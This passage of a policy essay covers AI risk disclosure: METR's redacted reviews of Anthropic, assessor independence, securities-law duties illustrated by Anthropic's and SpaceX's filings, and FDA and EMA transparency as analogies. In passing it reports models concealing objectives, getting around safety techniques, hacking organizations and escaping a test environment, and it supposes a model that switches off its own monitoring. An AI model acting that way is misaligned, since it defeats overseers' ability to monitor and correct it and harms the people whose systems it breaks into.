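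In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors on 14 August. In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two".

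The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false. But readers couldn't tell whether the company meant 1.3 or 1.97, or that it had serious doubts about whether the figure was above or below two. Those doubts mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

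The missing words don't seem to contain a trade secret, since a rival that read "just below two, and possibly above" would learn nothing about how to speed up its own research. Anthropic seems to have accepted this by November, when it let METR publish an estimate of about two and discuss the private wording.

The public waited about twelve weeks for the correction. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in that time as it previously would have in five and a half months.

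Readers also need to know exactly what the factor measures, which is no secret either. Anthropic's August figure was the speed of its research relative to what it would have been without AI. METR's November estimate was the company's rate of progress relative to its own past rate. Suppose the old rate was 1, the new rate is 2, and AI supplied 80% of the increase. Without that contribution, the rate would be 1.2, so AI has made progress 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. On those assumptions, Anthropic could have doubled its pace while AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two.

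### Evidence that would help rivals

The redactions in the November assessment are much harder to judge than the wording of the August report. Nobody outside the two organizations knows exactly what the hidden passages contain, but it is easy to guess how different readers would use them.

| Evidence METR could not describe | What the public might learn about the risk | What a rival might learn |
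|---|---|---|
| Intermediate measures | Whether progress is speeding up before a new model appears | Which measurements predict a better model |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Whether better methods explain the acceleration | How much improvement is possible, and perhaps where to look |
| Details of bottlenecks | Whether something will soon slow progress down | Which obstacles to work on first |
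| Forecasts | How much time there is to prepare | What Anthropic expects to have, and when |

A developer can often publish a result and keep the method secret, as with data filtering, but that doesn't work well for a bottleneck. The public would learn almost nothing if METR wrote that a shortage of some resource might slow Anthropic down, but naming the resource and the date would tell rivals what to stockpile. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

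Publishing the evidence could also speed up the whole field, which is the danger METR was investigating. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, defended the redactions in November on much the same grounds that White later gave Byrne.

These are good reasons to keep the evidence off a website, but not to withhold it from a legislature that would read it in confidence. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and he endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. If granted, Byrne's request for a confidential copy would give British legislators similar access without compulsion.

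Some of the evidence may soon become less sensitive. In the autumn, Anthropic gave METR measurements from pretraining, and in December Kaplan published the company's pretraining loss. Outsiders can't tell whether this disclosure overlaps with anything Anthropic had redacted. A fixed date for reconsidering each redaction would help historians and later assessors, but not a government that has to decide now whether to ask developers to slow down.

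### Reviews in which redaction mattered less

Most of METR's earlier reviews depended less on hidden evidence. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed five redactions in a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labeled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of those four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. It thought that publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about some of the information in one.

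The label on that fourth passage could matter in California. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets but has no general exception for commercially sensitive information, so a passage like this might have to be published unless it also met the legal definition of a trade secret. An official who saw only the label would have had no reason to question it.

The Frontier Risk Report covered four competing companies, yet METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The redactions to METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 didn't affect its conclusions either. Sato, who works at METR, listed them as details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report.

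Much of the difference is probably because these reviews were mainly about what models can do and how they behave. An assessor can describe how a model tried to cheat on a test without revealing how the developer trained it, but would have to describe a company's research to explain why it is accelerating.

An absence of redactions can also be misleading, because a developer that summarizes sensitive material from the start has nothing to redact. In its updated review of the February 2026 risk report, METR explained that Anthropic had not asked for comments on any specific redactions. But METR also noted that the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and a survey of employees. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

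### How far an assessor can criticize its host

METR has been willing to publish unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It criticized the survey's small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer, an error that readers of the published report would have struggled to find on their own. METR still agreed with the claim because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Anthropic was expected to revise the report.

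METR can do this partly because of how it raises money. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it does not accept funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Under the Illinois law, by contrast, the developer will hire the auditor.

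Assessors can depend on developers for access as well as money. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and to avoid depending on it financially or operationally. METR uses a lot of free access to developers' models, and it could not have studied Anthropic's research without Anthropic's permission. It acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

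The same project shows how a developer can use that control. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and working on safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic also offered a METR employee a job while the two organizations were working together. The employee declined, METR disclosed the offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the employee's work.

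METR admitted to similar weaknesses in the Frontier Risk Report. It depended on good relations with the companies, it faced a high bar for contesting redactions, and a company could leave the project silently. The last may be the most serious. If five companies join a study and one leaves after reading its private report, the public sees four fairly reassuring results and no sign that a fifth company took part. Publishing the list of participants on the first day would solve most of this problem without revealing anything about anyone's technology.

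METR's confidentiality rules also limit its employees to public information when they comment individually on a developer. An employee who knows from private evidence that a company's public statement is misleading usually has to wait for METR to publish something official, as it did twelve weeks after the August report.

An assessor also can't easily catch a developer that sets out to deceive it. METR conceded after the 2025 pilot that its practices would not hold up against a company trying to game the review. Sato thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review the GPT-5 evaluation before publication because METR had not intended the evaluation as "a robust formal oversight artifact". That defense weakens as governments and companies give assessors a larger role. In its October announcement, Anthropic mentioned a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors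 or evaluators.

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, raises the more basic objection that if the evidence stays private, the field has to rely on opaque judgment and can't develop standards. In the November assessment, for example, outsiders can challenge the assumptions METR chose for its benchmark analysis, but they can't check how it interpreted the redacted estimates of algorithmic progress.

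Without the assessment, though, the public would have had only Anthropic's account. METR's work on unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more plausible than a single jump, and outsiders could not have shown this from released models. The assessment also revealed the private doubts about the factor of two. These benefits are substantial, even if a law should eventually guarantee the access that METR now has to negotiate.

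*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes some better terms that OpenAI accepted in agreements it signed on 16 November with METR and three other organizations. One of the four organizations, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

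Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He also compares the work of Goodfire, another of the four, to contract work, because its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. An assessor that reports mostly to the developer may make the developer's models safer, but it doesn't tell the public much.

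Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule that it can't publish important information from an employee interview unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from a careless remark by someone who doesn't know the whole story. It could also keep an accurate warning out of the report, because an employee's most useful statements are often the hardest to confirm from documents. If OpenAI refuses to attest to a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions.

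## What securities law makes AI companies tell investors

An assessor sees what a developer agrees to show it, but a developer that sells shares to the public must also disclose what US securities law requires, and investors can sue over false or incomplete statements. At least two companies that train frontier models are now publicly traded. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, raised $75 billion when it went public in June. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

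Before such a sale, the company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Most of it is the prospectus, the document that goes to buyers. SEC staff read the filing to check whether the company has disclosed enough, and they can ask for changes. They do not assess whether its products are safe.

### Risk factors and known trends

The SEC's Regulation S-K sets most of the filing's required contents. Item 105 requires the company to discuss the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. It discourages warnings that any company could give and requires a short summary if the discussion runs past 15 pages.

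Item 303 requires management, in its own account of the business, to describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue, income or access to cash. Under the SEC's guidance, an effect can be "reasonably likely" even if the chance of it is less than even, as long as that chance is more than remote.

Suppose a developer's safeguards fail more often with each new model, and large customers have begun to ask for refunds. Item 303 probably requires management to discuss the trend, because it is known and already costs money. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the next model causes a disaster is probably too remote for Item 303, but the company would still have to consider it under Item 105.

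These rules may change. SEC chairman Paul Atkins opened a review of Regulation S-K in January 2026 to cut disclosures that investors don't need.

### When a danger is material

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, the leading case is *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), in which Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied merger talks that were under way. The Supreme Court held that courts should weigh both the probability of the event and its magnitude for the company. It rejected a rule that merger talks become material only once the two sides agree on the main terms.

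A hypothetical AI developer has annual revenue of $40 billion and a market value of $400 billion. One model brings in 70% of the revenue, or $28 billion. During internal use, this model has twice switched off the software that records its actions, and no customer knows. Its staff estimate a 5% chance that the model will do the same at a customer within a year and cause serious damage. If that happened, the company would withdraw the model for six months, losing $14 billion in revenue, and pay $6 billion in compensation.

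The expected loss is 5% of $20 billion, or $1 billion. A 60% chance of refunding $50 million for service outages has an expected cost of $30 million. The outages are twelve times as likely, but the model's behavior matters far more to an investor. A lawyer who asked only whether each event would probably happen would disclose the outages and omit the model's behavior. The Court didn't set a numerical threshold, though. If the staff put the chance of the $20 billion loss at 0.01%, the expected loss would fall to $2 million, and the company could more plausibly omit that risk.

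The weak point in this calculation is the 5%, which rests on two episodes. The company might say that two episodes prove nothing. Matrixx, which sold a cold remedy called Zicam, made a similar argument in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Doctors had told Matrixx about patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, which made up about 70% of the company's sales. Matrixx kept forecasting strong growth and called the reports unfounded. When investors sued, it argued that the reports could not be material because they were too few to be statistically significant.

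The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so investors may reasonably care about such evidence too. But the Court also said that the mere existence of adverse reports is not enough to make them material, and that courts should look at their source, content and context.

This reasoning fits AI incidents well. If logs clearly document a model switching off its own monitoring even once, that can be enough for the company to know the model is capable of it. Statistically significant data would help the company estimate how often this will happen.

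### Silence and half-truths

A company doesn't have to disclose a fact merely because it is material. It has to disclose the fact only if a rule requires it or if something the company has said is misleading without it.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the investor Moab argued that Macquarie's silence about a threat to its business was fraud because Item 303 had required the company to disclose it. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a heavy, high-sulfur fuel oil, and an international shipping rule was about to restrict such fuels. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its filings, and its share price fell by about 41% after it announced that customers were renting less storage.

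The Supreme Court unanimously held that pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the SEC's main antifraud rule that covers misleading statements. The rule does cover half-truths, in which a company makes a statement but omits a fact that would change its meaning. Investors must also prove that the company intended to deceive them or, in most courts, that it was reckless.

If a listed developer never mentions testing to investors, it can keep the memo about the skipped safety test private without having made a false statement. If it tells them that it tests every model as its safety framework requires, the memo shows that the statement is false. California's SB 53 makes such cases easier to bring because it requires large developers to publish a framework, so they can't stay silent about what they promise to do. Judges often dismiss vague statements such as "safety is our priority"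 as too general for anyone to rely on, but a promise to run a named test before release is much more specific.

A company faces stricter liability for the registration statement it files to sell shares. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the company left out a material fact that the rules required, even if it said nothing misleading. The Court pointed to this difference in *Macquarie* and noted that the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules. Investors suing under Section 11 also don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They therefore have a stronger case when an AI developer leaves a risk it had to disclose out of a registration statement than when it leaves the same risk out of a later report.

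### Four business days for a cyberattack

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a listed company to report any cybersecurity incident it considers material. The company has four business days to describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business. It may leave out technical details that would hamper its response.

The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident, though the SEC forbids companies to delay that decision unreasonably. Suppose a developer finds on a Monday that someone has copied its model weights, and concludes on Friday of the following week that the theft is material. Its report is due the following Thursday, 17 days after the discovery. SB 53's usual deadline is 15 days from discovery, so California could receive a report before investors do if the theft also met the state's narrow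 definition.

A company can delay the report on national security grounds only if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. If a foreign intelligence service had stolen the weights, for example, investigators might want time to work before the thieves learned that the theft had been discovered. The initial delay can last up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by another 30 days and, in extraordinary national security cases, by 60 more. Any delay beyond those 120 days needs the SEC's agreement.

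Item 1.05 would miss many of the incidents that matter most for AI safety because it covers only unauthorized events that endanger the company's own systems or data. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the stolen data belonged to Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI had been listed at the time, it could have argued that it didn't have to report the break-in, though the models' escape from their test environment might have qualified. An evaluation showing that a model can help build a weapon isn't a cybersecurity incident. Banking trade groups petitioned the SEC in 2025 to repeal Item 1.05, partly because publicity can help attackers.

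### How a listed company keeps its secrets

The company must attach its important contracts to its filings, and those contracts may contain real secrets. Since 2019, it has been able to black out a contract term without asking the SEC first, as long as the term is not material and the company treats it as private. It must mark each omission, and SEC staff can demand the full text. The company can instead apply for confidential treatment under an older procedure, usually by arguing that the passage falls under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act.

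Neither route lets a company hide a material risk. A material term fails the first test, and under SEC staff guidance, information that the disclosure rules require is not normally suitable for confidential treatment. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. A developer with commitments on that scale might redact the hourly price of a chip in one contract, but it could not redact a clause that let its main supplier cut it off after a safety incident, because losing the supplier could ruin the business.

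Unlike the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, securities law therefore sets a point at which the need to know outweighs secrecy. Companies can accept this because they can usually describe a risk, and what it might cost them, without revealing the secret behind it.

### What Anthropic told investors

Before any AI developer had published such a filing, commentators wondered how its lawyers would describe the risk that AI could destroy civilization. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock risk factor that gave "no guarantee" that the company's products would not do so. The website The State of AI expected the lawyers to describe the danger in more familiar terms.

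Anthropic filed its *S-1* on 26 October 2026. About 90 of the filing's roughly 300 pages concern risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems without suitable safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," but it presented this as a concern that people inside and outside the company had raised, not as its own estimate. Mowshowitz criticized the filing for mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and for treating most alignment problems as ordinary business matters.

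In more specific passages, Anthropic told investors that its most capable models had already shown abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted the company's warning that a misaligned model could weaken the controls on its successors, because Claude models write a large share of Anthropic's code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Anthropic also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result." That admission is useful to anyone who relies on alignment scores, not just investors.

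Anthropic was vaguer about incidents. It wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", without saying which safeguards failed, how often or with what result. Anthropic had separately disclosed that its models had hacked three organizations on their own during tests, as ABC News reported. Investors might struggle to sue over missing detail of this kind, because repeating a public fact adds little to the information already available to the market, but someone who read only the warning would still be poorly informed.

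### The research threshold

The most important safety news came in the amendments. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares how the company described that threshold over about two weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic told readers |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | S-1 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
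| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It did not think this model had met the threshold, but was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

A company can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic said Mythos 5.2 was not close to doing. The other is to observe or expect two years' worth of normal progress in one year, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely. The system card doesn't contradict the second amendment, because the card concerned a single model and the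 amendment concerned the company's overall direction.

The change on 2 November acknowledged that a failure previously described as possible had happened. Companies can be sued for presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred. Facebook warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so, and in 2023 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue over the warning. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case, then dismissed it without a ruling. Anthropic's lawyers probably had the Ninth Circuit's decision in mind, though SEC staff may also have asked for the change. The SEC usually publishes its letters to a company some weeks after a review ends, so outsiders may eventually find out whether they did.

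Zinner found no separate announcement of the 10 November determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public seems to have learned from a document written for investors that Anthropic had met one of its main safety thresholds. SB 53 requires developers to publish their thresholds but does not clearly require them to announce promptly that they have met one.

Zinner points out that the amendment doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. METR had seen some of Anthropic's forecasts but couldn't describe them because of the company's redactions.

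Anthropic could have said whether it expected the doubling within six months or two years, and how confident it was, without helping competitors much. A rival could learn something from a date, but investors and governments need some idea of the timing to act on the warning.

### SpaceX's warnings about Grok

SpaceX, which develops AI as well as rockets and satellites, lists a delay to its Starship rocket as the first risk in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A few pages later, the filing describes the danger of AI mainly as a legal and commercial problem. It lists "AI deception" as an exposure alongside deepfakes, defamation and privacy. It also names SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as laws that could raise costs, delay new systems or force the company to restrict features.

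SpaceX was more concrete than Anthropic about some present harms. It named the "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode of its chatbot Grok, and said they carry heightened risks of explicit, exploitative or deceptive content. It disclosed investigations into claims that people had used its AI to make nonconsensual sexual images of adults and sexual images of children. It also named inquiries by Ireland's data protection regulator and the US Federal Trade Commission. Investors can look up these proceedings, which they can't do with an unspecified failure of safeguards.

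SpaceX also told readers not to treat its mentions of past events as a complete list, or as a statement about whether a risk had already occurred. This disclaimer is presumably meant to prevent lawsuits like the one against Facebook, but it should not protect a specific sentence that presents a known incident as only a possibility, because investors would still be misled about that incident.

Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a complaint from investors that SpaceX had left out important information about xAI. The complaint was largely about accounting. SOC Investment Group wanted to know why SpaceX had not tested whether xAI's assets had lost value. That is a sensible question for a shareholder, but the public could not use the answer to judge whether Grok is safe.

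### Whether the warnings bind anyone

Mowshowitz says that most of an S-1 is boilerplate, and a warning doesn't oblige the company to reduce the risk. Anthropic's policy includes plans for a company that meets the research threshold, such as recording critical AI development and watching for suspicious behavior by both people and AI systems. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally," and putting the threshold in a prospectus doesn't commit it to them either.

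Warnings also protect the company that gives them. An investor who has read that the models may take harmful actions at scale would struggle to accuse the company of hiding that risk if a model later does so. This helps explain why companies list so many dangers.

But the company is liable if what it says is wrong. Under Section 11, buyers can recover up to the price at which the company offered the shares, so the theoretical maximum for an $81.3 billion offering is $81.3 billion. Real awards would be far smaller, but SB 53's highest penalty is $1 million per violation. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care, which gives people outside the safety team a financial reason to check whether statements about safety are true. Congress also excluded initial public offerings from the statutory protection for many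 forecasts, although judges may still give weight to specific warnings.

METR, which had read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, thought that the public version understated the acceleration. The public wording could have exposed Anthropic to this liability if it had appeared in a prospectus. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company omits facts that undercut it. The same reasoning applies to the determination of 10 November. Investors could not win merely because Anthropic kept its forecasts secret, but they might if the forecasts supported the opposite conclusion.

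To recover damages under Section 11, investors would also have to lose money. The section compensates buyers for a fall in the share price, and the company can avoid liability for any part of the fall that had another cause. News that AI is speeding up a developer's research could well raise its share price, so the company might owe no damages for a misleading statement about that danger.

Investors also need to be able to sue. In September 2025 the SEC said it would no longer delay an offering because the company required shareholders to use arbitration. Arbitration is usually private, so the public could lose access to internal documents that lawsuits tend to reveal. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026) wrote to SpaceX in June about the company's accountability to shareholders, which also matters here to people who own no stock.

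### Investors and the people at risk

The State of AI argues that the rules on risk factors assume the worst outcome is financial. This is a problem because investors and the public can rank dangers in opposite orders. Suppose the invented developer also faces a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost society $10 trillion. Its shareholders can't lose more than the company's $400 billion value, so their expected loss from the catastrophe is $400 million, less than half the $1 billion they stand to lose from the model that switches off its monitoring. The catastrophe's expected cost to society is $10 billion, ten times that model's.

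Shareholders and governments may even disagree about whether something is bad news. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Meeting the research threshold is partly a sign to shareholders that the plan is working, but it is a warning to a government that wants time to prepare.

Investors and users need different details about the same incident. If a flaw in a medical model garbles patient records, investors want to know how much it will cost the developer, while a hospital using the model has to know which patients' records it garbled and how to spot the errors. The developer can meet its duty to investors with an estimate of lost sales, which is useless to the hospital. If the flaw is too small to affect the share price, the developer may not have to tell investors about it.

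Money paid to investors also wouldn't help most of the victims, who would need to sue under other laws. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its S-1 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Anthropic's legal form narrows the gap a little. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. This gives the directors legal room to disclose a danger even if the share price falls. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, so the hospital's patients can't.

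## Medicines and chemicals: publishing safety data while protecting the recipe

A hospital can find out far more about a new drug than about an AI model it is considering buying, even though drug companies guard their secrets at least as closely as AI developers do. Drug law in the United States and Europe distinguishes information about how a medicine affects people from information about how a company makes it. American chemical law makes much the same distinction, and regulators have had decades to find its weaknesses.

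### One drug from trial to market

Suppose a company has developed a pill for migraine. Before giving it to anyone, the company sends the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal studies, its trial plan and details of how it makes the pill. The FDA keeps this file confidential and normally won't even confirm that it exists. The first human trials, called Phase 1, mainly check whether a small group of volunteers can tolerate the drug. US law doesn't require the company to publish the results of these trials.

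The rules for later trials are stricter. Within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, the company must register the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public government website, and state what it will measure. Readers can then notice if it later reports a different, more flattering measure. Results are generally due a year after the trial ends, though the company can delay them while it seeks its first approval for the drug. The law firm King & Spalding's note *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) traces these duties to a 2007 statute.

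When the company applies for approval, it gives the FDA its trial data and a full account of how it makes the pill. FDA inspectors can also visit the factory. If the FDA approves the drug, it publishes its reviewers' analyses and a label that lists the ingredients and known side effects. Federal law bars the agency from revealing production methods, as Baker Botts notes, but lets it disclose clinical trial data. The FDA has generally disclosed less than the law permits, and anyone who wants the company's own full trial reports usually has to request them under the Freedom of Information Act.

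Once the pill is on sale, the company has 15 days to tell the FDA about any side effect that is both serious and unexpected. Patients and doctors can send in reports too. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2025), the FDA began updating its public database of these reports daily in August 2025, but many reports are voluntary and some are inaccurate. The database doesn't show how many people took each drug, so 200 reports of fainting could come from a thousand patients or a million. Researchers still use it to decide what to investigate.

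| Stage | What the public can see | What the company shows only the FDA | What the company can keep to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human trials | Often nothing | Animal studies, the trial plan and early manufacturing details | Compounds it tried and dropped |
| Later trials | The design and chosen measures, then a summary of results | Safety reports while the trial is running | Research notes on other drugs |
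| Application | Very little, unless the FDA publishes a rejection letter | Results for each patient and the full production method | Sales forecasts |
| On the market | The label, the FDA's reviews and side-effect reports | The production method and later changes to it | Work on its next drug |

Most of what the company keeps even from the FDA has little to do with whether this pill is safe.

### Results that companies don't report

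In the 1990s the company that later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) tested its antidepressant paroxetine on children and teenagers. A 1998 internal document advised that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to say the trials had not shown the drug to work. In 2001 researchers published one of the trials, Study 329, and described paroxetine as effective and generally well tolerated in teenagers. Their paper listed suicidal thoughts and behavior under "emotional lability". Less favorable trials remained unpublished.

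In 2003 GSK gave the British drug regulator the results of its trials of paroxetine in young people. The regulator found more self-harm and potentially suicidal behavior among patients on the drug than among those on a placebo, and within weeks it told doctors not to prescribe paroxetine for depression in anyone under 18. The New York Attorney General sued GSK the next year. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to publish summaries of its trials. Independent researchers later reanalyzed the original data from one of the paroxetine trials, Study 329, and concluded in 2015 that the drug had been neither effective nor safe for the teenagers who took it.

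The unpublished results would not have helped a competitor make paroxetine, but they threatened GSK's sales because doctors who saw them might have stopped prescribing the drug. An AI developer might have much the same reason to hide the memo about the skipped safety test.

Many companies and researchers still don't report clinical trial results when the law requires it. In an internal analysis, FDA (2026) found no results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely past their legal deadline. On 30 March 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 trials. Some of those trials had public funding, so commercial secrecy can't fully explain the missing results. The reminders asked for voluntary compliance, but the FDA can follow up with formal notices and eventually fines.

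A failure rate of almost 30% after nearly two decades is poor. But the FDA could calculate it only because the trials were already on a public register. Nobody could calculate the same figure for AI evaluations, because developers don't have to register a test before they run it.

### Rejection letters

If the FDA decides it can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter that lists the problems. For decades it treated these letters as confidential unless it eventually approved the drug, so companies could choose how to describe a rejection to investors and patients.

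Companies tended to leave out the FDA's reasons for not approving their drugs. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* describes a 2015 analysis in which FDA researchers compared 61 of the agency's letters with the companies' press releases. The letters contained 687 reasons, and the press releases mentioned 93 of them, or about 14%. The law firm Debevoise's client note *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) reports that when the FDA had called for a new trial to settle a question about safety or effectiveness, about 40% of the announcements omitted this.

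In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters into a public database. Every letter concerned a drug the FDA had later approved, and most were already public (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). The bigger change came in September, when the FDA released 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. The agency removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the letters but leaves in the company's name.

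The FDA's redactions follow the line between a drug's recipe and its effects fairly closely. Debevoise found that the agency often redacts manufacturing details heavily but leaves much more of its criticism of clinical trials visible. A reader might learn, for example, that a trial was too short to detect heart problems, but not which production step left an impurity in the tablets.

Publication also seems to have changed what companies themselves disclose. When Disc Medicine announced in February 2026 that the FDA had rejected its drug bitopertin, it published the agency's letter. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* contrasts this with how biotech companies used to behave. A company has less to gain from a selective summary if its investors can soon read the original.

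Some drug companies object to how the FDA publishes its letters about unapproved drugs. In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling, on behalf of a company it didn't name, petitioned the FDA to give companies notice and a chance to object. *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) summarizes the firm's research on 127 published letters. At least 36 of them revealed applications that had not been public before, although FDA regulations protect the existence of such applications from disclosure. The firm did not accuse the FDA of releasing a trade secret, but it complained that the agency had chosen the redactions without consulting the companies.

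The petition also argued that competitors could benefit from advice that the applicant had spent months and a lot of money to get. This is true, but it is partly a reason to publish, because a second company that learns from the letter that a trial design doesn't work can avoid putting patients through the same useless trial. The request for notice is more reasonable, because a company is more likely than an official to spot a stray manufacturing detail. The notice period would need to be short, or companies could use it to delay every letter.

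The FDA paused publication in April. Marty Makary, the commissioner who had championed the policy, left in May. The agency released another 14 letters in July. Fierce Biotech reported that it had used the pause to improve how it reviewed and redacted letters, and had proposed a rule to confirm its power to release them. Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency appeared to have stopped publishing again by 12 November.

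The policy is vulnerable because it depends on the agency's discretion. A lawyer quoted by RAPS (2026), a society for regulatory professionals, argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations, and the agency has asked Congress for explicit authority. Redacting the letters also takes a lot of staff time. Scott Gottlieb, an earlier commissioner who had favored publication but dropped the idea, later wrote that this was the obstacle and "never industry objections."

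### Europe and the PTC judgment

Under Policy 0070, in force since 2015, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the clinical reports that companies submit with their drug applications, including those for drugs it refuses. Companies can propose redactions but must justify each one, and the EMA decides whether to accept it. The agency reported that about 0.01% of the 1.3 million pages it published in the first year, or roughly 130 pages, contained commercial redactions. It suspended most of this work in 2018 while it moved from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and restarted it in stages from 2023.

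People can also ask for documents under the EU's general law on access to documents, which applies to the EMA as well as the Commission. PTC Therapeutics, an American drug company, went to court over a request under this law for a trial report on Translarna, its treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Another drug company had asked the EMA for the report, according to cep's *Third party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*. The judgment of the EU General Court, which heard the case first, describes the trial as the main clinical study before the drug's conditional approval. PTC asked the EMA to keep the entire report confidential, and the EMA refused.

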